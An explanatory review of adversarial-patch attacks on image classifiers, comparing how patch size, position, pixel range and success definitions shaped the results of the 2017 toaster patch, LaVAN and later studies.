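# How the size and position of an adversarial patch affect its success against image classifiers

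## What is an adversarial patch, and how are its size, position and success measured?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, printed as a sticker or pasted in digitally, whose colours an attacker has computed so that an image classifier misclassifies any picture containing it. Most earlier attacks changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, whereas a patch visibly replaces a few pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Anyone with a printer can put one on a table or a wall. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first one meant to work in any scene. Researchers have since asked how large a patch must be, where it works best and how much the rest of the scene matters. Their answers on size range from 0.5% of the image to more than 10%, partly because they defined size and success differently.

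### Classifiers and their scores

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. The network first computes a score for every class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

s_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

Here l_k is the logit of class k. The model predicts the class with the largest s_k, and that value is its confidence (the notation follows *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022)). For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give s_k values of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Only the differences between logits matter, so a patch can change the prediction by raising a wrong class's logit or lowering the right class's logit. With two classes, the model predicts the one with the larger logit, however small the difference, but a confidence of 90% requires a difference of about 2.2.

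A classifier's confidence may not match its chance of being right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the confidences of the networks of that time did not match true probabilities, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models become more overconfident as images move away from the training data. A picture with a patch in it is far from the training data, so when a model calls it a toaster with 99% confidence, the figure reflects how strongly the model responded but is a poor guide to the chance that the model is right.

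Most of the measurements use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each photograph has one correct label, even if it shows several things.

The two relevant kinds of network are convolutional networks and vision transformers. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and Inception v3, slide small filters across the image and combine the results layer by layer, so that later layers respond to larger areas. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treat each tile as a token. An attention mechanism determines how much each token contributes to the others. With 16-pixel tiles, an image 224 pixels on a side gives 14 rows of 14 tokens, or 196 in all.

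### How an attacker computes a patch

Pasting a patch into an image is simple arithmetic. Let x be the image, p the patch's pattern laid out on a canvas of the same size, and m a mask that equals one where the patch goes and zero everywhere else. The patched image is

x' = (1 − m)x + m·p

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Both Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, and Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, describe the operation with such a mask. Under the mask the original pixel disappears, and its replacement may be as different from it as the attacker likes. An attack that spreads faint noise over the whole image has a budget of brightness. A patch attack has a budget of area, plus a choice of where to spend it.

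The pattern p comes out of an optimisation. Ordinary adversarial images often stop working after a slight change of angle or lighting, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising for average success over many random changes. They named the method Expectation over Transformation. Brown and colleagues adapted it to patches. Write A(p, x, l, t) for the image x with patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The attacker looks for

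p̂ = argmax_p E_{x, t, l} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the class the attacker wants and E stands for the average over random images, transformations and locations. In practice the computer draws an image, a place, an angle and a size, pastes the patch in, and reads off the log-probability of the target class. It then works out how a small change in each patch pixel would raise that number, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and starts again with a new draw. Averaging over images keeps the pattern from depending on one background, and averaging over locations keeps it from depending on one spot.

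The positions used in training limit where a patch later works. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) attacked an object detector, a model that finds and boxes objects instead of labelling the whole image. A patch trained only at the centre of the frame suppressed 95% of detections there, but about 18% when shifted by one pixel. A patch trained at random positions suppressed 72%.

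Pintor and colleagues made ten patches, which other researchers have reused, each measuring 50 by 50 pixels in images of 224 by 224. They trained each patch on only 20 images, rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting it by up to 68 pixels from the centre. An upright patch was therefore always at least 19 pixels from the image's edge during training. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) later tested the same patches well outside these conditions, placing them all over the image and also shrinking their sides to a half and a fifth of the original length.

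A patch computed by this kind of averaging is universal, meaning that it works on many images that were not used to compute it. An image-specific patch is computed for one image and usually for one position in it, and the attacker can exploit both. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that first looks for a vulnerable position in the image and then computes a pattern for that position.

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier output a chosen class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as success, so the attacker replaces the target label in the objective with the true label and reverses the objective's sign.

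The attacker's access to the model also matters. In the white-box case, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In the black-box case, the attacker has neither, and often fits the patch on other models, hoping it will also work on the target. A patch that succeeds on a model it wasn't fitted on is said to transfer. To measure transfer, Brown and colleagues fitted a patch on four ImageNet models and tested it on a fifth.

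### Coverage and side fraction

Coverage is the patch's area as a percentage of the image's area. Side fraction is the patch's side divided by the image's side. For a square patch on a square image, coverage is the side fraction squared, written as a percentage.

| Image side (pixels) | Patch side (pixels) | Side fraction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 42 | 0.140 | 1.97% |
| 224 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.20% |
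| 224 | 16 | 0.071 | 0.51% |
| 224 | 25 | 0.112 | 1.25% |
| 224 | 50 | 0.223 | 4.98% |
| 224 | 84 | 0.375 | 14.1% |

The 42-pixel patch comes from Karmon and colleagues. Sixteen pixels is the width of one token in a vision transformer, the unit that Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) attacked in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*

Coverage depends on the square of the patch's side length, so halving the side quarters the coverage. On a 224-pixel image, going from 50 pixels to 25 reduces it from 4.98% to 1.25%. The squaring is easy to get wrong. Kimhi and colleagues describe their 10-pixel patch as covering barely 2% of the image, when it covers 0.20%. A patch's size in pixels also means little without the size of the image, since a 42-pixel patch covers 1.97% of a 299-pixel image but 3.52% of a 224-pixel one.

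Papers also state size in other ways, which need converting to coverage. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) reports a strong drop in success once the patch's side is less than 30% of the image's, which is a coverage of 9%. A round patch covers about 79% of the square that encloses it. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sets patch size relative to the object, at 20% of the object's area by default. If the object fills a quarter of the frame, the patch has a coverage of 5%.

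A 50 × 50 pixel patch can be placed at 175 × 175 = 30,625 different whole-pixel positions in a 224 × 224 pixel image. Some researchers use one fixed position, such as a corner, others choose positions at random, and Kimhi and colleagues tested a grid of positions two pixels apart. These are all positions in the frame, and they don't determine where the patch lies relative to the object. The lower right corner may show empty lawn in one photograph and a dog's hind leg in another.

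### From a printed patch to a share of the image

For a printed patch, the attacker picks a size in centimetres and the camera turns it into coverage. The standard projection equation, which Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, use for their simulated patches, puts a point that lies a distance X off the camera's axis and Z in front of it at f·X/Z in the image, where f is the focal length. A flat patch of width w that faces the camera from a distance d is therefore f·w/d wide in the image. With a field of view of angle θ, the camera sees a strip of the world 2d·tan(θ/2) wide at that distance, and this strip fills the image from edge to edge. Dividing one width by the other gives

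side fraction = w / (2d·tan(θ/2))

coverage = w² / (4d²·tan²(θ/2))

for a square patch in a square image. If the software crops the photograph to a square first, θ is the field of view of the crop. Coverage falls with the square of the distance, and a wider lens lowers it too.

With a 60-degree field of view, the value in those simulations, a camera's view is 1.15 m wide at a distance of one metre. A sticker 20 cm wide at that distance has a side fraction of 0.17 and a coverage of 3%. Its coverage is 0.75% from two metres and 12% from half a metre. To cover a tenth of the image from two metres, the sticker would have to be 73 cm wide. The attacker chooses the sticker but seldom the camera's position, and Fendley and colleagues point out that a camera can always be placed where the patch looks arbitrarily small.

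Turning the patch away from the camera narrows it roughly by the cosine of the angle, so a turn of 60 degrees halves its coverage. Success drops by more than coverage does. In the 2021 simulations against a ResNet-50, success fell steeply at about 60 degrees and was close to zero by 70, where the patch still has a third of the coverage it has when facing the camera. The distortion of the pattern evidently reduces success as well.

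Success also doesn't fall steadily with distance, even though the share of the image a patch covers shrinks with the square of the distance. Yuan and Zhang printed targeted patches, each computed from a single view of one scene, stuck them on objects such as a stop sign and a laptop, and had a vision transformer classify photographs of them. In photographs taken almost head-on, the patches succeeded 63% of the time from less than a metre away, 61% between one and three metres, and 25% beyond three.

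### What counts as a success

Targeted success is the share of patched images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Untargeted success is the share of correctly classified clean images that the model misclassifies once the patch is added. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly with the patch. Papers use "attack success rate" for several of these measures and their variants.

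Studies differ in how strictly they define success. Karmon and colleagues computed a separate patch for each image and scored the same attack three ways. It succeeded in 79% of cases if the model had to name the target class with at least 90% confidence, in 91% if the target only had to rank first, and in 98% if any wrong class counted. A study can also count the attack as successful when the target ranks below first place but still near the top. Against GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, the patches of Pintor and colleagues put the target class first in 9% of images, among the top five in 33% and among the top ten in 48%.

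Papers also calculate the success rate over different sets of images. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, divides the number of successes by the number of adversarial images tested, which counts mistakes the model would have made anyway as successes. Kimhi and colleagues include only images that the model got right without a patch. Gu and colleagues, who compare models in pairs, include only images that both models got right.

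Robust accuracy converts into untargeted success if the clean accuracy is known. With clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R,

untargeted success = (C − R) / C

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly when they are clean and 20 when they carry the patch. It has lost 60 of its 80 correct answers, so untargeted success is 75%. Counting every wrong answer over all 100 images would give 80% instead, and the loss in accuracy is 60 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the model still misclassifies, with the patch, every image it got wrong when clean. If it gets some of those right, the true success rate is above 75%.

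The values below come from applying the conversion to Pintor and colleagues' 2022 results for 50-pixel patches placed at random near the middle of the image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Untargeted success (converted) | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 58.0% | 9.4% | 84% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 28.9% | 59% | 43.1% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 27% | 1.7% |
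| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.5% | 49.5% | 21% | 0.5% |

SqueezeNet and ResNet-18 were among the models used to compute the patches, but the other two models were not. (Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images.) The attack on MobileNet failed when measured by targeted success, but it still made MobileNet misclassify more than a quarter of the images it had classified correctly before.

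The measured success rate also depends on how the patch's position is chosen. Kimhi and colleagues found that a universal patch with a side of 50 pixels fooled a ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random, but that 84% of images had at least one position where the patch fooled the model. The higher figure describes an attacker who can try every position on each image and keep the best.

Measured success also varies by chance. Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 images, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points when success is near 50%. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained the same detector patch ten times with different random seeds and saw success vary by up to 3.75 points. The choice of software can matter far more. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that one well-known attack, which uses small changes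 to the image instead of a patch, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, on a scale of how close an attack comes to the best known result. They consider comparisons across papers unreliable while metrics, models and computing budgets differ. For patches, a gap of a few points between two papers is weak evidence of a real difference, and even a large gap is hard to interpret without checking what each paper counted as success.

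### Why a benign control patch is needed

An opaque patch that covers a dog's head may cause the model to misclassify the image, whatever is printed on the patch. Testing a benign control patch (grey, white or random) of the same size in the same position shows how many errors come from covering pixels alone. This control matters more for larger patches, which hide more of the picture, and for patches placed on the object. Without a control, a curve of untargeted success against coverage combines the effect of covering pixels with the effect of the adversarial pattern. The untargeted rates of Kimhi and colleagues, and the converted rates in the table above, include errors from covering.

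Researchers use the control in different ways. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compare the number of objects a detector finds with the adversarial patch to the number it finds with a white patch in the same place. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) test detectors and vision-language models in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They keep only the images that the model still gets right under a grey patch, and report the share of those that it gets wrong under the adversarial patch. They argue that the raw success rate overstates the effect of the pattern, and that subtracting the failures that occur with the control patch can understate it.

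In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 100 images correctly. Adding a grey square makes it misclassify 30 of them, and adding an adversarial patch makes it misclassify 80, including the same 30. The patch's raw success rate is 80%, and subtracting the grey square's 30% leaves 50 percentage points. But the model still classified only 70 images correctly with the grey square, and the adversarial pattern caused errors on 50 of those, or 71%. The last two figures differ more when the grey square causes more errors, so the difference matters most for large patches.

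As a baseline, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that occur from the same viewpoint without a patch. This removes the effect of a difficult view, but not the effect of the patch hiding what is behind it. Difficult views are common outdoors and at a distance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that a detector got worse at finding a cut-out figure of a person as the camera moved away, both with a random patch and with no patch. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster as the control for their toaster patch, to test whether the computed pattern worked better than an ordinary picture of the target.

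A control matters much less when measuring targeted success, because covering part of a picture rarely leads a classifier to output one particular class out of a thousand. When Athalye and colleagues applied their random transformations to unaltered images, the model classified them as the randomly chosen target class 0.01% of the time.

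## How much of the image did the 2017 adversarial patch have to cover?

The toaster patch that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017 had to cover about 10% of an image to make a classifier label the image a toaster in roughly nine trials out of ten. In those trials, the attacker had full access to the models and the patch was placed at a random position. A disguised version had to cover about 35%. The 2017 paper printed its results as curves without a table of values, so both numbers come from Karmon and colleagues, who read them off the plots a year later.

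### The experiment

Brown and colleagues reported how success varied with patch size for one target class, "toaster", on five convolutional ImageNet classifiers from 2014 to 2016: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. For each patch size, they pasted the scaled patch at a random location in each of 400 random test images and counted how often the model classified the image as a toaster. A round patch that covers 10% of the image is 107 pixels across for the models that take 299-by-299-pixel images and 80 pixels across for those that take 224-by-224-pixel images.

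"Adversarial Patch" (2017) compared four conditions, including three attacks. The single-model white-box attack used a patch computed and tested on the same network. The ensemble white-box attack used one patch computed on all five networks together, and its success was averaged over the five. The black-box attack used a patch computed on four networks and tested on the fifth. The difficulty of that test depends on which network is left out. VGG16 and VGG19 share a design and differ mainly in their number of layers, so a patch computed on one is more likely to work on the other.

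The fourth condition, the control, was the photograph of a real toaster, pasted in the same way. It did far worse than the computed patches, although they also look a little like toasters. The computed pattern therefore affects the network in a way that a picture of a toaster doesn't. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the pattern being more "salient" to the network than real objects are.

### Reading the curves

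Karmon and colleagues' figure of 10% applies to the white-box setting, and they don't distinguish the single-model patch from the ensemble patch. By "about 90% of the tested conditions" they presumably mean nine out of ten combinations of image and position. In a 2018 blog summary of the paper by Brown and colleagues, Adrian Colyer also described the white-box patches as very successful at 10% of the image's size, but he didn't give a success rate. Neither he nor Karmon and colleagues give a figure for the black-box curve or the toaster photograph.

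The curves appear to show results for one pattern that was computed to work across a range of sizes and tested at many of them. An attacker who knows how big the patch will appear could compute a pattern for that size alone. That pattern might succeed while covering less of the image, but the curves can't show how much less.

Brown and colleagues concluded that the patch fools classifiers "regardless of the scale or location of the patch". The claim about scale is too strong, since the patch's success rate rose with its size and they said that a reliable universal patch has to be fairly large. They based the claim about location on an average over random positions.

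### Is the 10% an area or a side?

The caption gives the patch's scale "as a fraction of the size of the image", which could refer to either. For a round patch the two readings are far apart:

| Size on the plot | If it is the share of the area | If it is the share of the side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | coverage 10%, diameter 0.36 of the image's side | coverage 0.8%, diameter 0.10 of the image's side |
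| 35% | coverage 35%, diameter 0.67 of the image's side | coverage 9.6%, diameter 0.35 of the image's side |

Karmon and colleagues treated the patch's size as a share of the image's area, writing that the patch has to "cover" about 10% of the image. Brown and colleagues also measured by area when they compared their patch with an attack that changes one pixel in a 32 × 32 image, which they gave as 0.1% of the pixels.

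Some related code, however, suggests that Brown and colleagues' axis shows the side fraction. *craft_attack_patch.py*, a program for attacking a classifier of skin images, evidently descends from the toaster code, since it has an option for a peace-sign mask and a comment that gives "always a toaster" as an example of a target. Its "scale" setting, which the program describes as the size of the patch relative to the image, multiplies the patch's diameter, so a patch at a scale of 0.4 covers 12.6% of the image. This reading of the axis assumes that Brown and colleagues plotted a setting of this kind directly.

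The horizontal axis most likely shows the patch's area rather than its side length, although neither the caption nor the related code confirms this. If it showed side length, a universal patch would have reached 90% targeted success while covering less than 1% of the image. Later measurements make that unlikely. Pintor and colleagues' patches, at 5% coverage, reached only 43% and 61% on two of the models used to compute them, and the sharp drop that Fendley and colleagues reported begins at 9%. Both results fit a threshold near 10% of the area much better than one near 1%.

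### What random placement averages over

Each point on the curves combines results from easy and hard positions. A success rate of 90% could mean that the patch fails on one image in ten wherever it is placed, or that it fails on every image in a tenth of the positions. Only the first would matter to an attacker who can choose the position. In the workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues suggested that an attacker could put the patch inconspicuously in the background, but they didn't measure success separately for patches on the background and on the object.

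A larger patch also has less room to move, because *craft_attack_patch.py* always keeps the whole patch inside the frame. If the 2017 experiment followed the same rule, a round patch covering 10% of the image hid the exact centre in about 24% of its possible positions, and one covering 27% or more hid it in all of them. Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, so the largest patches would nearly always have covered part of the subject.

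A bigger patch can therefore work better both because it gives the network more of the pattern and because it hides more of the competing object. The curves combine the two effects. Hiding the object can't explain the result alone, because the toaster photograph hid just as much at the same size and still did poorly.

### The cost of a disguise

The plain patch is conspicuous, and a person who looks closely may recognise a toaster in it. Brown and colleagues therefore made versions that look like decoration. They computed the patch so that its colours stayed close to a tie-dye pattern, and used a mask to give it the shape of a peace sign.

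*craft_attack_patch.py* shows how the tie-dye part can work. The program looks for the patch p that minimises

E[ −log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ] + (α/2)·‖p − d‖²

The first term is the ordinary patch objective with its sign reversed, so it falls as the target class becomes more probable. In the second term, p is the patch, d is the tie-dye picture, and ‖p − d‖² is the sum of the squared colour differences between them over all pixels. The weight α sets how much resemblance matters, so the result ranges from the plain patch at α = 0 to little more than a tie-dye picture when α is very large. Brown and colleagues also described a stricter version, in which no pixel may differ from the starting picture by more than a fixed amount.

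The peace sign mask also limits the attacker by reducing the number of pixels they can choose. One option in the program blacks out the pixels under the mask, and another shows the patch only where the mask is, leaving the original picture visible elsewhere.

A disguised patch needs more pixels because the attacker has less freedom in choosing each one. Karmon and colleagues read the results as showing that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to do as well as an undisguised one covering 10%. In a 299-by-299-pixel image, that increases the patch's diameter from 107 pixels to 200. Brown and colleagues concluded that a disguised patch keeps much of its power, which is true at large sizes. But a patch two thirds as tall as the image is hard to overlook, even if a person takes it for art.

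The 35% figure is specific to these disguises. A patch pulled less strongly towards the tie-dye picture should need to cover less of the image, but it should also hide the pattern less well. Karmon and colleagues give only a single figure, which doesn't separate the area needed because of the colours from the area needed because of the sign.

### Other targets and newer models

One target class is a narrow basis for a general claim about size, especially since Karmon and colleagues later found some targets, such as "baseball", much easier to force than others, such as "volcano". In *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019) repeated the 2017 attack with ten randomly chosen target classes on VGG-19 and Inception v3. For each target, they computed a patch on 999 training images, one from every other class, and pasted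 it at random locations in test images from those other classes. They set the patch's size as a share of the image's area. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of the target object.

Gittings and colleagues were mainly testing a different way of computing the pattern. They trained a small image-generating network to produce the patch, which favours natural-looking textures, instead of adjusting its pixels directly. Their patches and those made by the 2017 method performed about equally well, and both beat the photograph, so the advantage over an ordinary picture is not limited to toasters. When they used patches computed on Inception v3 to attack VGG-19, the two methods performed equally well once the patch covered more than a quarter of the image.

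Gittings and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas Brown and colleagues counted only "toaster". The two measures can differ widely on a model the attacker had no access to, as they did for Pintor and colleagues' patches on MobileNet, so the patch may have caused wrong answers more often than the 2017 black-box curve shows. The photograph in the 2019 experiment partly controls for errors caused by covering the object.

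Newer designs than the five networks of 2017 are also vulnerable to this kind of patch. *IAP* used the 2017 attack as a baseline in 2025, again with "toaster" as the target. The square patch was 84 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, covering 14% of it. Targeted success in the white-box setting was as follows:

| Model | Type | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 99.1% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 100% |
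| Swin Transformer Tiny | vision transformer | 99.8% |
| Swin Transformer Base | vision transformer | 97.9% |

The Swin models date from 2021 and compute attention within small windows of the image. These rates may overstate the 2017 method's success, because the comparison focuses on attacks that compute a new patch for every image. If the toaster patch was also recomputed for each image, the task was easier than creating a universal patch. The figures show that a patch covering 14% of the image can control a vision transformer's output, but they don't establish how large a universal patch must be.

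### The printed sticker and the phone app

Brown and colleagues also printed the patch on a standard colour printer. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the sticker on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to compute the patch. They provided a video of the demonstration but did not report a success rate over many photographs. They advised readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

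A printed patch must be large or close to the camera to meet the size thresholds. By the projection formula given earlier, a camera with a 60-degree field of view must be within about 24 cm of a round sticker 10 cm wide for the sticker to cover 10% of the image, and within about 13 cm for it to cover 35%.

The researchers then tried the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones whose model they hadn't used to compute the patch. The app sometimes gave the answer they intended, but only when the patch took up a significant fraction of the picture, more than in the banana photograph. They didn't report a threshold or a success rate. The results were weaker than the black-box results on digital images. The researchers suggested this might be because they hadn't optimised the patch for printing, unlike the makers of an earlier attack that used printed spectacle frames.

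## How did LaVAN succeed with 2% of the image and without touching the object?

LaVAN, short for "localized and visible adversarial noise", appeared in January 2018, a few weeks after the toaster patch. Karmon and colleagues made Inception v3 output a class of their choice by replacing a 42-by-42-pixel square near the corner of the image, which covered 1.97% of its 299 by 299 pixels. In the first experiment, they had full access to the model, computed a separate patch for each image and position, and allowed pixel values outside the valid range for an image. They then computed universal patches, some of them with ordinary pixel values. The
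patches with ordinary values still made the target class the top prediction in 74% of unseen images, but reached 90% confidence in only 28%.

### The attack step by step

Karmon and colleagues wanted to find blind spots in image classifiers and didn't try to make a working sticker, so they could leave out the random rotations and changes of size that the toaster patch had to withstand.

Starting from a blank patch, the program adjusts the pixels in repeated gradient steps, as in the 2017 attack, but with a different objective. Each step raises the target's logit and lowers that of the class the attacker wants to displace. The program stops once the model gives the target at least 90% confidence, or after 10,000 steps. In symbols, the attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

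l_target(x') − l_source(x')

where x' is the patched image and the source is the class the model gave the clean image. The step-by-step listing of the algorithm differs slightly from this formula, since it lowers whichever class currently ranks first. The difference matters when the patch pushes a picture of a dog towards "wolf" on the way to "baseball", because the program then has to push "wolf" down too.

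Brown and colleagues had maximised the logarithm of the target's probability instead. The gradient of that quantity is

∇l_target − Σ_k s_k ∇l_k

where s_k is the softmax value of class k. At the start, the source class usually has nearly all the probability, so the sum is close to ∇l_source and both objectives move the pixels in the same direction. They diverge later. Once the target has a probability of 90%, the 2017 objective gives the target's own logit a weight of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while LaVAN's still gives it full weight. Karmon and colleagues report that working with logits speeds up the computation. The loss probably has more effect on how quickly an attacker finds a patch than on how small the patch can be.

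For the image-specific attack, LaVAN chose positions around the corners, where a patch is least likely to cover the main object. It relied on this placement and didn't report how much of the object each patch hid. A small patch is less likely to cover the object, since a 42-pixel square spans only a seventh of the image's width, while a square with 10% coverage is 95 pixels wide and spans almost a third. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, decided against pasting squares of that larger size at random into the ImageNet validation images because they would hide most of the objects' detail.

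### Pixel values that no image can hold

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1 for the network. Karmon and colleagues used two kinds of patch. In "network-domain" noise, the values may fall outside the 0 to 1 range, while in "image-domain" noise, the program cuts them back to that range after every step.

Network-domain noise lets the attacker make up for a patch's small area with large input values. The first layer of a convolutional network multiplies the input values by fixed weights and adds them up, so a value of 10 can change the sum ten times as much as a value of 1. Karmon and colleagues compare this to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. Cameras and ordinary image files can't produce values that large, so the attacker would have to feed the numbers directly into the network.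 The paper shows these patches rescaled so that a screen can display them.

### One patch for one image

All of LaVAN's image-specific results, including the 79% success rate at 90% confidence, come from network-domain noise. In one example, the model's prediction changed from quail (99.8% confidence) to spiny lobster (94.6%).

The number of trials is uncertain because both versions of the preprint report it inconsistently. Karmon and colleagues write that they tested 100 random combinations of image, target and position, then give the 79% as a share of 110 combinations, and later mention 75 successes out of 100. The inconsistency makes little practical difference, because a rate of 79% measured on 100 trials has a margin of error of about eight points.

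The patches were sensitive to position. When Karmon and colleagues shifted one by a single pixel in any direction, the model returned to the original class with high confidence. The objective had rewarded success only at one exact position. Pavlitskaya and colleagues later saw a similar collapse in the success of their fixed-position patch against a detector.

Moving a patch to another image also failed, unless they moved a border of the original picture along with it, about 25% wide on each side. If that means a quarter of the patch's width, the patch and border together were 63 pixels wide and covered 4.4% of the image. The pattern evidently depended on the pixels around it, which makes sense in a convolutional network because filters near the patch's edge combine pixels from both sides of it. Gu and colleagues found a related sensitivity in vision transformers in 2021. A patch computed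 for one token still worked when they shifted it to cover another token exactly, but not when it straddled several.

The image-specific results have little bearing on printed patches, because an attacker can place a patch to the exact pixel when editing an image file but not when putting a sticker in front of a camera.

LaVAN's image-specific attack can also work without impossible pixel values. Naseer and colleagues ran it with values kept in the valid range on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They placed 42-pixel patches at random along the borders and allowed 1,000 steps for each image, a tenth of LaVAN's limit. The accuracy of Inception v3 fell from 75.6% to 11.0%, an untargeted success rate of 85%. This rate may be lower than LaVAN's 98% because of the limit on pixel values, the smaller number of steps, or both.

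### One patch for many images

To make universal patches, Karmon and colleagues changed the procedure so that each step used a random image from a set of 100 and a random position. They stopped when the model had given the target at least 90% confidence 30 times in a row. The revised version of the paper covers 14 target classes, with a network-domain patch and an image-domain patch for each.

LaVAN tested these patches on 100 other images, usually in the bottom-right corner. It also moved each network-domain patch across each image in steps of two pixels. If the steps ran both horizontally and vertically, there were 129 × 129 = 16,641 positions per image and about 23 million classifications in all.

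| Patch | Pixel values | Position | Target with at least 90% confidence | Target ranked first | Original class displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific | unrestricted | near the corners | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal | unrestricted | average over all positions | 83% | not reported | 97% |
| Universal | unrestricted | bottom-right corner | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal | in range | bottom-right corner | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

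The last column uses a slightly different definition of untargeted success from the one given earlier. Karmon and colleagues counted a success whenever the patch changed the model's prediction, even if the prediction for the clean image was already wrong.

Patches trained at random positions no longer failed when moved by one pixel. LaVAN mapped one example in full, a "volcano" patch on a picture of a gondola, and the probability of "gondola" dropped to nearly zero wherever the patch was. The sweep includes positions on top of the object, so its 83% and 97% don't show what a patch can do from the background alone. The corner results are better evidence for that.

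Patches in the corner reached 90% confidence less often than the average across positions (43% against 83%), but displaced the original class slightly more often (100% against 97%). The two sets of results may not come from the same patches. The first version of the paper reported 82% and 98% for the sweep with 20 target classes, and the revised version reported 83% and 97% with 14. Both versions give the same corner results of 43%, 89% and 100%, so Karmon and colleagues may have carried them over from the first. The gap between 43% and 83% is therefore weak evidence about how much position matters.

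Keeping the patch's pixel values in range lowered success in the corner by about 15 percentage points on both targeted measures and by 21 points on the untargeted one. When an in-range patch displaced the original class, the model predicted the attacker's target class 94% of the time, so merely hiding part of the image can explain few of the patch's successes.

These patches also look somewhat like their target classes. Karmon and colleagues described their first, out-of-range patches as static noise, but in the revised version of the paper they point out fur, eyes and overall shapes, especially in the image-domain patches. Some look like a small picture of the target class, as the toaster patch looks like a toaster.

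### Is LaVAN a better patch than the one from 2017?

Readers often set LaVAN's 2% beside the 10% that the toaster patch needed, as though they measured the same thing. The experiments differed in several ways:

| Factor | Toaster patch (2017) | LaVAN's universal patches (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Models used to compute the patch | one, four or five networks | Inception v3 |
| What varied during training | image, position, size, rotation | image, position |
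| Pixel values | in range | unrestricted or in range |
| Target classes | toaster | 14 classes |
| Test position | random | bottom-right corner, or all positions |
| Test images | 400 for each patch size | 100 |

Brown and colleagues also tested patches computed for one network, so LaVAN's use of a single model matters less than it may seem. A patch that must survive rotation and scaling has to work under more conditions with the same pixels, but neither team measured how much harder this makes the attack. Of the factors in the table, Karmon and colleagues isolated only the effect of pixel values.

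Only LaVAN's universal image-domain results can be fairly compared with the toaster patch's. By the 2017 measure of success, LaVAN's success rate was 74.1% at 2% coverage, while the toaster patch's was roughly 90% at 10%. LaVAN's result is strong for such a small patch and beats the success rate of Pintor and colleagues' patches at 5% coverage, although those had to work on several models and at several angles.

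Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, provides a more direct comparison. He wrote his own versions of both attacks and ran them on the same three networks, with 400 random ImageNet images. His LaVAN patches were image-specific, with a random target for each image, while his 2017-style patches were universal and aimed at "toaster" or "golf ball". With 2% coverage and a confidence threshold of 90%, the success rates were as follows:

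| Model | LaVAN, image-specific | 2017 method, toaster | 2017 method, golf ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 71.4% | 55.1% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Inception v3 | 57.5% | 19.8% | 29.8% |

LaVAN did better than the 2017 patch on every network, by 16 to 45 points. But each LaVAN patch was fitted to one image, while the 2017 patch was meant for any image, so the difference mostly reflects the advantage of knowing the image in advance. Hayes regards the two methods as broadly equivalent. He attributes the 2017 patch's weaker results to its being designed to work on unknown models and when printed.

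On Inception v3, at 2% coverage and a 90% confidence threshold, LaVAN's in-range universal patches succeeded 28.3% of the time. Hayes's 2017-style patches succeeded 19.8% and 29.8% of the time, assuming he scored them by the same threshold. The two studies still used different positions and targets, but these results show no sign of a large advantage for LaVAN's method. Its reputation for needing a fifth of the area comes largely from the image-specific attack and the out-of-range pixel values.

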